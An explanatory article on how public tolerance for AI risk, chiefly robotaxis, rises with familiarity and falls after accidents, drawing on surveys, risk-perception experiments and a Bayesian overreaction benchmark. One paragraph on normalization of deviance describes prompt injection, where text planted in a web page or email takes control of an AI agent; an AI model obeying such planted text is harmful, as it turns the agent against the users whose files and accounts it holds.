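# How public tolerance for AI risk changes with familiarity and after accidents

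## What risk tolerance is and how it is measured

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that people will accept from an activity, given its benefits. It differs between activities, so the same person may ski every winter but object to a chemical plant nearby. People often accept a technology's dangers more readily as they get used to it, and less readily after a well-publicised accident. Engineers and psychologists began to measure risk tolerance around 1970, when nuclear power and other large technologies raised the question of how safe is safe enough. Governments now face the same question about artificial intelligence (AI), as companies sell systems that drive cars and answer medical questions.

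The usual measures of risk tolerance give conflicting results for robotaxis, which are taxis that drive themselves with no human driver on board. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), found that American drivers' comfort with the idea of riding in one fell significantly over those years. Yet Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, more than tripled its rides in 2025, to 15 million (Waymo, 2026). By the following spring it was selling 500,000 rides a week, twice as many as a year earlier, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. FutureSearch notes that the company still gave the figure as "over half a million" in November 2026. The fall in comfort may since have stopped. The confidence index in JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*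 (2026) was 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026, and Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, wrote in October that Americans may be warming to the cars.

Part of the explanation is that very few people account for all those rides. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026 in which only one adult in twenty had ever taken one. Ridership can multiply within such a small group even as attitudes nationally become less favorable on average. The number of rides also depends on where the company offers cars (ten markets by the spring of 2026), so it measures supply as well as willingness. The same person can also fear driverless cars and still ride in them.

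### Perceived risk, acceptance, trust and reliance

Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge an activity to be, whether or not they accept the danger. Acceptance is willingness to let the activity continue at that level of danger. Trust is the expectation that a particular system will do its job, and reliance is leaving the job to it.

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 American citizens, has separate questions for most of these. On perceived risk, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless one, 7% thought the driverless car was safer, and 12% saw no difference. On acceptance, 31% would support driverless taxis in their own town and 51% would oppose them. On reliance, 4% had already ridden in a driverless car and another 32% said they would want to. Since only 19% thought a driverless car was at least as safe as one driven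 by an average person, at least 13% of the sample would want to ride in one without believing it is that safe.

People's trust in self-driving vehicles depends on the task. JD Power found that 54% of vehicle owners had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, and 31% to carry children. People can also trust the technology more and still want as much control over it. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in early 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport as more reliable, but just as likely to want a manual override and a say for local communities.

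A standard model from decision research shows how someone can keep the same fears and still become a customer. The psychologists Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, give it in this form:

willingness to take a risk = perceived benefit − *b* × perceived risk

The number *b* is the weight a person gives to danger relative to benefit. Willingness can rise because the activity looks safer, because the person minds danger less, or purely because the benefit has grown. Benefits probably explain much of people's willingness to ride in robotaxis. When YouGov asked about the advantages of a driverless taxi over one with a driver, 45% of respondents chose the absence of tipping, 40% chose availability at all hours, and only 17% chose fewer accidents. In the same year, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company had worsened while the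 share who would consider using it had risen.

### Revealed preference: inferring tolerance from existing risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring risk tolerance from accident statistics. He assumed that society, by trial and error, had reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of any established activity. If so, the death rate that people live with in return for a given benefit is the rate they find acceptable. Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, put a money value on the benefit of each, and compared the two. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable. People also seemed to accept risks about a thousand times greater when the activity was voluntary.

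In *Revealed Preferences*, an early examination of Starr's figures, Otway and Cohen call the method by that name and contrast it with psychological surveys. The method is attractive because it relies on what people do. An article from the Cato Institute states the economic premise that a person can reach any level of injury risk by choosing suitable activities and goods, and will pursue a risky activity until the added accident harm from doing a little more would equal the added benefit.

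That premise holds only if people know the risks and have alternatives, which is often not the case. Pedestrians in Phoenix, for example, did not choose to share crossings with robotaxis. In the YouGov poll, 62% said they would feel unsafe on foot in a city with driverless cars, but a measure of tolerance based on ride counts leaves all of them out. Involuntary exposure can even produce the pattern that Starr interpreted as people accepting more risk in return for more benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people rated less voluntary technologies, such as electric power, as more beneficial, and suggest that society may be readier to impose a risk when the benefit is large. High risk and high benefit would then go together in the statistics even if nobody exposed had agreed to the trade. The method is also hard to apply to a new technology, which has no settled death rate.

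### Expressed preference: asking people directly

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues studied risk tolerance by asking people directly. They gave 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, a list of 30 activities and technologies, including alcoholic drinks, bicycles, nuclear power and X-rays. Some participants judged the risk of death that each item posed to society, and the rest judged its benefits. They ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial as the lowest item.

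Everyone then judged whether each item could be riskier, was acceptable as it stood, or was too risky. Those who chose "too risky" said how many times safer it would need to be, and those who chose "could be riskier" said how many times riskier it could become. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one where further safety would not be worth its cost. Dividing an item's perceived risk by the "times safer" figure gives its acceptable risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The people who had rated risks gave motor vehicles a risk of 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6.3.

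When surveys ask people how safe something should be, they set stricter limits than the ones they live under. In 1978, half of all judgments were that an item should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that it could be riskier. By 2013 the share of "should be safer" judgments had fallen to about 26%, but participants still wanted skiing, a voluntary activity, to be 7 to 12 times safer. In more recent surveys, people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times safer than human drivers. Respondents can write down a large number without giving anything up, whatever the instructions say about trade-offs. Their answers still have some value, because behavior doesn't always show what risk people find acceptable. People may drive a car they think is too dangerous because there is no bus.

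The relation Starr reported between benefit and acceptable risk looks weak in these data. The 1978 participants allowed more risk for more beneficial items, with correlations of 0.42 in one group and 0.31 in the other. In 2013 the correlations were slightly negative and not significantly different from zero.

Judging something dangerous is different from wanting it made safer. Handguns, the odd case in the later study, had the highest perceived risk on the list (77), yet participants on average asked for almost no reduction. A split between people who wanted guns far safer and people who would accept more risk could also produce this average, but only about 8% of all judgments in the study were that something could be riskier.

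### Dread risk and unknown risk

Fischhoff and colleagues also had participants rate every item on nine characteristics, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were so strongly correlated that two dimensions captured most of the differences between items. These are dread risk, which is how uncontrollable and catastrophic a hazard feels, and unknown risk, which is how new and poorly understood it seems. The table gives the loadings that Fox-Glassman and Weber found in 2013. A loading shows how closely a scale moves with a dimension, from −1 to 1. A positive loading means that ratings closer to the second-named end of the scale go with more of that kind of risk.

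| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Unknown risk | Dread risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Immediate to delayed harm | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Known to unknown, for the people exposed | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| New to old | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | −0.18 | 0.85 |
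| Common to dreaded | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certainly not fatal to certainly fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The dimensions were less clear-cut in 1978, when controllability correlated mainly with the unknown-risk dimension. Nuclear power scored high on dread in both years. It was an outlier on unknown risk in 1978 but ranked only tenth of the 30 items in 2013.

Neither group of participants rated an AI system, so where one would fall on the scales has to be inferred, and the answer depends on the system. A robotaxi is new, which raises its unknown risk, but the harm from a crash is immediate and visible. Its passengers have no control, which raises dread, but a single crash kills few people. A hack that reached many cars at once could kill more, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that 68% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about the hacking of fully self-driving vehicles. A chatbot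 probably falls high on unknown risk, because any harm it does tends to be slow and hard to trace, and fairly low on dread, because people choose to use it. An AI system that people believe could escape human control, or help someone build a weapon, would fall near where nuclear power did in 1978.

In 2013, the items with the highest perceived risk were dreaded but well understood, so a high score for unknown risk does not by itself make people think an activity is deadly. The poorly understood items had lower acceptable risk levels, partly because the acceptable level is calculated from perceived risk.

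### Habituation and learning

Unknown risk should fall as a technology ages, and tolerance may then rise through habituation or learning. In habituation, people respond less to a risk after repeated exposure, without new evidence that the risk has fallen. In learning, they change their judgment because of evidence. People who are learning become more worried when the safety record is bad, but people who have habituated do not.

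Personal experience is poor evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a passenger takes 100 robotaxi trips without injury. If the chance of injury were *p* per trip, the chance of 100 trips without injury would be (1 − *p*)^100, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 3%. The trips therefore teach the passenger how smoothly the car brakes, but they rule out only injury risks above about 3% per trip. Evidence about serious crashes has to come from a whole fleet. In September, Waymo (2026) published a record covering 270 million miles, from which it estimates that its cars had prevented 841 crashes with injuries. A passenger who relaxes after 100 trips, rather than after studying figures like these, has mostly habituated to the risk of a serious crash and learned little about it.

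Surveys seldom separate learning from habituation. Batur and Pendyala found that nearly 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car would be comfortable riding alone in one, against 21% of those who had not. Learning or habituation could explain that gap, but so could the fact that people who are already comfortable are more likely to book a ride. The drop in "should be safer" judgments between 1978 and 2013 is just as hard to interpret. Fox-Glassman and Weber think it likely that many of the activities had become both safer and more familiar, and they warn that the two small samples came from different populations. Ratings of both dread and unknown risk rose, by contrast, for school and college football, plausibly because of news about concussion, which would mean that people were still learning about the risks after decades of familiarity. Both ratings also rose for vaccination,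 although vaccines had become safer.

Different terms describe such changes in populations, organisations and individuals. Risk normalization occurs when a population perceives less risk from a hazard as it becomes common. Normalization of deviance occurs when an organisation's staff gradually accept departures from their own safety rules because no harm has followed so far. Automation complacency is poor monitoring by a person who has come to expect an automated system to work. It matters most for partial driving automation, in which the system steers and controls speed while a human driver must keep watching the road.

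Accidents, by contrast, lower tolerance. An accident's signal value is what it appears to indicate about future danger, as distinct from the harm it caused. A response is an overreaction only if it exceeds what the evidence from the accident supports, judged against a stated benchmark.

A regulator can adjust a safety limit as public judgments of acceptable risk change (a tracking threshold), or fix it in advance and protect it from short-term changes in those judgments (an anchored threshold). A tracking threshold brings new evidence into the rules when tolerance has risen through learning, but it also loosens the limit when tolerance has risen through habituation, even though nothing has become safer.

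## Theories of why tolerance rises with exposure and falls after accidents

Most theories of why people become less worried about a technology do not depend on it becoming safer. They are based on what people see around them or have experienced so far, and both can be poor guides to rare accidents. Theories about the effect of accidents focus on what people think an accident means, which can matter more than the number of deaths.

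### Common technologies and fast-growing ones

The main evidence for risk normalization in whole populations comes from comparisons between countries. Lima, Barnett and Vala (2005), in *Risk Perception and Technological Development at a Societal Level*, used a survey of environmental attitudes from 2000, with representative samples from 25 countries. The survey asked people how much various technologies threatened the environment, and the paper compared their answers with economic indicators of how common each technology was in their country and how fast it was growing. People perceived less risk where a technology was common and more where it was growing quickly. Perceived risk was highest in countries that had little of a technology but had recently seen it develop fast.

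As a rough summary of those correlations (not a model that Lima and colleagues fitted), one could write:

perceived risk = constant − *α* × prevalence + *β* × growth

with *α* and *β* both positive. Prevalence and growth are separate terms, so a technology that is already common and still spreading fast pushes perceived risk down and up at once. Chatbots may be in this position. Robotaxis are still rare in the United States but spreading fast, which is the combination that went with the most worry in the 25 countries. AI also keeps gaining new abilities under the same name. Someone may have stopped worrying long ago about software that drafts letters and still be alarmed by a version that can spend money. A survey question about "AI" averages over both reactions, and the average could stay flat while each of them is strong.

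Lima and colleagues compared different countries in a single year, so they could not observe any country changing over time. If every country went through the stages that their comparison suggests, worry would rise while a technology spread and fall once its growth slowed. But countries where a technology is common may also be richer and regulate it better, in which case people there could be right to see less risk.

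In countries where technologies were common, people were more aware of environmental hazards, but surprisingly, greater awareness went with lower perceived risk in these results. Luís, Vauclair and Lima (2018), in *Raising awareness of climate change causes?*, interpret this as a way of coping, in which people play down a threat they know about and have to live with. If so, publicity about a hazard would not necessarily keep people worried.

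Luís and colleagues tested the idea on climate change, using survey answers from 46,221 people in 33 countries. In countries with higher carbon dioxide emissions per person, people tended to be more aware of the causes of climate change and to judge it less dangerous to the environment. This held after they controlled for national development and for each person's gender, age, education, politics and where they lived. The 2005 study did not control for individual characteristics. The size of the effect also depended on how concerned a person was about the environment in general.

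However, the study measured awareness with only one question, on whether a hole in the earth's atmosphere causes climate change, and counted people who correctly rejected the idea as more aware. Most of the earlier studies that Luís and colleagues review found instead that people who knew more about climate change perceived more risk. The pattern across countries has now appeared twice, in data from the same survey programme, but the coping explanation is much less certain.

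### Learning from one's own trials

People may also tolerate a risk because its bad outcomes are rare and they haven't experienced one yet. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested how 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of each gamble, including its odds. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each gamble. Pressing a button drew an outcome from its gamble, and the students could press the buttons as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

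One of the six problems offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which resembles a choice between paying for safety and running a small risk of disaster. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction Hertwig and colleagues expected if people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight.

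The students who pressed buttons stopped early, after a median of 15 presses per problem, or about seven per button. Of these students, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. Small samples tend to underrepresent rare outcomes by chance alone. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of some outcome, about 285 will see it exactly twice, which is the expected number. Another 323 will see it more often, and 392 will see it once or never.

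The problem is far worse for very rare events. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives the condition under which most people will see no event at all in *k* trials, when its chance is *p* per trial:

*k* < log(0.5) / log(1 − *p*)

If an event has a 5% chance of happening on each try, most people who try 13 times or fewer will never see it. For a crash that happens once in a million trips, the same is true of people who take up to about 693,000 trips, which is more than anyone takes in a lifetime.

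*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attribute this underweighting to sampling error. The students may have weighed what they saw sensibly but seen too little. The cause matters because statistics from a whole fleet of cars would correct a sampling error but might not change a habit of discounting rare events.

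An experiment that Erev describes suggests that the habit exists. Participants read the odds and then chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They chose the gamble 49% of the time before they saw any results and 65% of the time after five rounds of feedback. This comes close to pure habituation, since the feedback could not teach participants anything about odds they already knew.

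Experiments have found that people's choices reflect a rare and extreme outcome least about three trials after it and most 11 to 16 trials after it, which Erev calls the wavy recency effect. Hertwig and colleagues had earlier considered overweighting of recent outcomes as a possible influence, which would suggest a more immediate reaction. Erev proposes that people look back for occasions when the recent run of results resembled the present one, and that they find few when the run contains a loss, because such runs are unusual. In a worked example with a 10% chance of loss, a player on the 64th trial has about 44 comparable experiences if the last three results were good, but only about five if one of them was a loss. Those five will often include no further loss, so the player goes back to the gamble.

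Those trials involve small sums and follow one another quickly, so they cannot be used to estimate how many months the public takes to react to a plane crash. Most people also learn of a crash from the news, so they are more like the students who read the odds. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky that Erev summarises, 80% of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, as if they gave the described disaster more weight than its probability justified. Regular robotaxi passengers and people who only read about the cars may therefore disagree because they have learned about crashes in different ways. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents disagree about the side effects of vaccines for the same reason, since parents read the statistics while doctors have seen many vaccinations and hardly any seizures.

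### Social amplification and signal value

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposes that scientists, journalists, government agencies, campaign groups and friends each select and reinterpret news of an accident as they pass it on, which can strengthen or weaken public alarm. In this framework, people act on the news that reaches them, and their actions cause further harm, which may spread to other companies and industries.

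Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radiation, but the accident brought stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. Some of the response may have added to the danger, because operators shut down and restarted their plants more often for safety checks, and these are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

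Kasperson and colleagues expect more amplification when coverage is heavy or dramatic, when experts dispute the facts in public, and when the subject evokes powerful images such as mushroom clouds. They doubt that balanced coverage helps much, because reassuring claims may not cancel frightening ones. Their framework also covers attenuation, meaning weak reactions to serious hazards such as smoking, radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt. Direct experience can lower or raise concern. It tends to reassure people about driving and alarm them about floods.

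Signal value, which the psychologist Paul Slovic discussed in a 1987 article in *Science*, helps explain why the number of deaths is a poor guide to public reaction. A train wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because the public thinks it understands trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people conclude that nobody really understands or controls the hazard. An event with no victims, such as a regulator resigning on grounds of conscience, can also cause great concern if people infer that managers are hiding something.

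Signal value should therefore be greatest for technologies that score high on unknown risk. As a technology ages and people feel they understand it, each accident should alarm them less, even if it does as much harm as before. Self-driving cars may be a partial exception, because people have good reason to draw broad conclusions from a single crash. A fatal mistake by one human driver reveals little about other drivers, but the cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so a fault in one may be present in all of them.

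A weakness of social amplification is that it fits any outcome, since a strong public reaction can be put down to amplification of the signal and a weak one to attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues presented their work as an early framework and left open whether it would ever predict the response to a particular risk. They also denied that there is a "true" risk that the public then distorts, so their framework has no standard for calling a reaction excessive.

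### A benchmark for overreaction

Statistics can provide a standard for how much one accident should change an estimate of risk. The calculation here uses illustrative round numbers, not data from any real fleet.

Suppose that deaths involving a new kind of car happen at random, at some constant but unknown rate per mile. An observer starts with a rough idea of that rate, in the form of a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that cannot be negative. The distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which work like an imaginary record of *a* deaths in *b* miles. After *n* real deaths in *m* real miles, the observer adds the real record to the imaginary one:

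estimated rate = (*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *m*)

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 100 million miles, the starting estimate is one death per 100 million miles. The table gives the estimate just before and just after a first death, depending on how far the fleet has driven by then.

| Miles driven at the first death | Estimate before, per 100 million miles | Estimate after, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.97 | 1.94 |
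| 300 million | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The first death doubles the estimate no matter when it happens, because the numerator goes from 1 to 2. The second death raises the estimate by 50% and the tenth by only 10%. People who react strongly to the first death and mildly to the tenth may therefore be responding to the evidence about as they should, so weaker reactions to later accidents are not enough to show habituation.

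Under the same formula, after a death at 3 million miles, the fleet has to drive another 103 million miles without a death before the estimate returns to 0.97. If people became comfortable again long before that, with no other evidence such as a proven repair, habituation would explain the change better than learning.

The answer depends heavily on how sure the observer was at the start. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 1 billion miles, the starting estimate is the same, but the first death raises it by only 10%. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 50 million miles, the first death triples it. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether a reaction was too strong, and anyone who claims people overreacted should state the starting beliefs they are assuming.

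The formula also leaves out everything about a crash except that someone died. If investigators found that the company had concealed earlier failures, a much larger change in the estimate could be reasonable. Even a correct estimate of the risk does not determine how tolerance should change, because a small risk can double and still be small.

### Normalization of deviance in organisations

Engineers and managers usually have better evidence about a system than the public does, but they can still grow used to its faults. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets were supposed to contain hot gas. After several earlier flights, engineers found that gas had damaged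 the seals, though the design allowed for no damage. They analysed the damage, judged that enough margin remained and accepted the risk. Each safe return made it easier to accept similar or greater damage on a later flight.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. Managers approved the launch anyway. In Vaughan's account, they largely followed NASA's procedures, under which damage to the seals had come to count as normal, and did not knowingly gamble with lives.

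The shuttles' 24 earlier safe flights were weak evidence of safety because they ruled out only chances of disaster above about 12% per flight, by the same arithmetic as for a robotaxi passenger's 100 safe trips. The damaged seals were better evidence, and they indicated that the shuttles were dangerous. Normalization of deviance can therefore be worse than habituation, since people may treat a near miss as proof that the system has a safety margin.

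In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products. Language models can mistake text in a web page or an email for an instruction, so an attacker can take control of an AI agent by planting text for it to read. Rehberger argued that companies know about this weakness but give agents access to files and accounts anyway, and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

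The parallel is plausible, but Vaughan studied a single disaster in hindsight. Organisations that relax a rule and never have an accident attract much less study, so it is hard to say how often such drift ends badly. Some relaxation is also justified. Suppose a company requires a person to approve each payment that an AI agent makes. If the company decides beforehand how many deliberate attacks by testers the agent must withstand, and the agent withstands them, the company has some evidence for dropping the check. But if it drops the check because approvals are tedious and no money has gone missing, it is substituting the lack of trouble so far for evidence, as a complacent driver does with automation.

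### Repeats of the 1978 study

Living with a technology for a long time does not seem to be enough to make people stop fearing it. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people ranked 30 activities and technologies in nearly the same order in 2013 as in 1978. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for perceived benefit. Nuclear power still had the second-highest perceived risk.

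A stable ranking does not rule out habituation, because people could have grown used to everything at about the same pace. The raw scores are only relative, so they cannot show whether this happened. Ratings of separate risk characteristics are more informative. Between the two studies, the average item's rating on scales from 1 to 7 moved from 4.41 to 5.33 towards "old", and from 3.78 to 2.99 towards being precisely known to the people exposed. The average rating for dread barely changed, from 2.85 to 2.84, and people had come to see the risks as more likely to kill many at once. Familiarity seems to have made these hazards feel better understood without making them less dreaded. If the same happens with AI, people could use it for decades and still dread its worst accidents as much as they do now.

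The connection between perceived risk and the demand for safety weakened between 1978 and 2013. In 1978, the riskier people thought an item was, the safer they wanted it to become, with correlations of 0.66 among people who had rated risks and 0.75 among those who had rated benefits. By 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. Of the three technologies in the table, people in 2013 demanded the largest improvement from cars, whereas under the 1978 pattern they would probably have demanded it from nuclear power.

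| Technology, in 2013 | Perceived risk | Times safer it should be, people who rated risks | Times safer it should be, people who rated benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Exposure alone does not make people content with a risk, since respondents wanted cars to be safer even though cars are among the most familiar machines in the United States. They would have accepted about 1.3 to 1.4 times the present risk from commercial flights, although flying had the second-highest dread score on the list and an Asiana Airlines jet had crashed at San Francisco the month before the survey. Aviation deaths had fallen steadily since the 1970s while passenger numbers grew, so respondents may have learned that flying had become safer. Nuclear accidents had occurred at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and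 Fukushima since the original study, but respondents wanted a smaller safety improvement from nuclear power than from cars. These figures are all rough because the sample was so small.

A larger replication raises doubts about how well the two dimensions describe individual people. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) had 382 people rate 24 activities and technologies, including nine new ones related to contemporary concerns such as global warming and fake news. Dread risk and unknown risk reappeared in the ratings averaged across people, but individual ratings gave the two dimensions only modest support.

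Each participant rated both risks and benefits, and these individual ratings showed a very strong inverse relation between the two. Fox-Glassman and Weber had found no relation, but they had compared one group's average risk ratings with another group's average benefit ratings. The newer result suggests another way use could raise tolerance. Someone who comes to value a chatbot may also start to judge it less dangerous, without having learned anything about its dangers. Fear of a technology could also make people slow to see any good in it.

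## Experiments on how people judge machine risks and machine accidents

Researchers can show two groups of people the same death rate or the same crash and change only whether a human or a machine was driving. If the groups answer differently, the type of driver is the likely reason. Psychologists have used this design to measure how much safer people want machines to be than humans, and how people react when a machine fails. Most of the experiments on cars date from 2016 to 2021, when hardly anyone had ridden in a robotaxi, so participants were judging a technology they knew mainly from the news.

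### Four to five times as safe

The finding that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers comes from China and South Korea. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, first derived it from a survey of 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, analysed those answers again alongside new ones from 549 people in South Korea. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. They did not ask anyone how many times safer a car should be. The researchers inferred the ratio in four steps:

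1. They assigned each person at random to judge either human driving or self-driving, and gave everyone statistics on road deaths.
2. They showed each person eight death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million. For each rate, people chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The acceptance rate is the share who chose either of the last two.
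3. They fitted a logarithmic curve to each group's answers, so that acceptance falls by a fixed amount whenever the death rate rises tenfold.
4. They read the curves backwards. For acceptance rates of 30%, 40% and so on up to 80%, they found the death rate that each group would accept, and divided the rate for human driving by the rate for self-driving.

In symbols, each curve has the form

acceptance rate = *a* − *b* × log₁₀(death rate)

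If both curves have the same slope *b*, the ratio is the same at every acceptance rate:

ratio = 10^((*a*ₕ − *a*ₘ) / *b*)

where *a*ₕ belongs to the curve for human driving and *a*ₘ to the curve for self-driving. Liu and colleagues fitted the curves separately, so their ratios varied a little, and they reported the average.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio, deaths | 5.5 | 4.7 |
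| Average ratio, injuries | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Average ratio, property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Yearly deaths per 100,000 people that half would accept, human driving | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| The same, self-driving | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Actual yearly road deaths per 100,000 people | 8.5 | 18.8 |

Respondents also rejected the present risk of human driving. The actual death rate was more than eight times what half of the Koreans would accept and about 90 times what half of the Chinese would accept. People in both countries travel by road anyway, so the absolute numbers are a poor measure of the risk they will tolerate. The ratio is more useful because any tendency to answer strictly should affect both groups about equally.

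The ratio depends heavily on how well people distinguish between very small risks. Suppose acceptance falls by 20 percentage points for every tenfold rise in the death rate, and is 14 points lower for self-driving cars at any given rate. The formula then gives a ratio of 5. If people were more sensitive to the numbers, and acceptance fell by 40 points for every tenfold rise, the same gap would give a ratio of 2.2. Respondents who see little difference between one death in 100,000 and one in a million therefore inflate the result. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that respondents' difficulty with small numbers could have affected their curves.

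The researchers checked the figure of five by telling 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average human driver. They rated the acceptability of the risk of a trip at 4.61 on a 10-point scale, almost the same as the 4.62 another group had given for an ordinary taxi. That fits a ratio of five, but the researchers did not test ratios of three or ten, which might have fitted as well.

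### Distrust and fear

Two further experiments, on 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students, examined why people accept less risk from a machine. Each student imagined a trip with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, and read that the driver or car was as safe as human drivers are on average. Students found the risk of the self-driving trip less acceptable, by 0.73 points out of 10 in China and 0.56 in Korea. They also trusted the car about one point less than the taxi driver, and felt much more fear and dread about the self-driving trip.

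Liu and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups a third variable explains. Lower trust accounted for 0.48 points of the gap in China and 0.22 in Korea, while fear and dread accounted for no clear part of it in either country. Fear helped explain why Korean students were less willing to ride in the self-driving taxi, and it explained more of that difference than trust did. It seems that fear can make people less willing to ride without changing how much risk they consider acceptable.

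The researchers measured trust but did not vary it, so the analysis cannot prove that distrust caused the lower acceptance. The trust question was about the car's driving performance, so a student who did not believe that the car was as safe as an average driver would have given a low score. That student's demand for extra safety would reflect a higher perceived risk, not a stricter standard for machines, and a convincing safety record such as Waymo's might reduce that demand.

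### Drivers who think they are better than average

Americans also set strict safety requirements for self-driving cars, and those who think they drive better set stricter ones. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,745 people about how much safer than the average driver a ride would have to be before they would take it. Some answered about a self-driving car and others about a human driver for a ride-hailing company. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of average drivers' accidents. For comparison, a car four to five times as safe as the average driver would avoid 75% to 80% of them.

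In the same survey, respondents' median estimate was that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who placed themselves above a given level of safety were much less likely to accept a self-driving car that was only that safe. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most drivers in an online American sample wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would buy one, feel reasonably safe riding in one, or allow the cars to carry other people on public roads.

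Some of these drivers may be right that they are safer than average. If a tenth of drivers caused half of all crashes, the other nine-tenths would crash at about 56% of the average rate, and switching to a car 10% safer than the average driver would raise their risk to about 1.6 times its present level. But only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver. When Shariff and colleagues asked 896 other Americans to rank their own driving, the median answer was the 76th percentile, so many of them must have overrated themselves.

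Correcting people's overconfidence about their own driving did not measurably lower how safe they wanted self-driving cars to be. In May 2018, the researchers told half of 1,925 online participants that most people wrongly believe they are better than average at things such as driving. Those participants then rated themselves at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the others, and were less strict about human drivers. Across all participants, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona two months earlier, which could have made participants stricter about self-driving cars.

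A few people were more lenient with machines. Nineteen of the 449 people who ranked a self-driving car would have ridden in one that drove worse than almost everyone, while only one of 447 would have ridden with a human who drove that badly. Shariff and colleagues suspect that the 19 were enthusiasts. These people may resemble a robotaxi company's first customers more than the average respondent does.

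### The same crash with a human or a machine driving

People tend to judge a crash more harshly if a machine was driving. According to the summary by Liu and colleagues, Liu, Du and Xu (2019) found that people rated crashes involving self-driving cars as more severe and less acceptable than equivalent crashes involving ordinary cars. Legal training does not seem to remove the difference. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave accident cases to 967 trial judges. The judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human driver for the same accident, and they treated the injuries as more serious.

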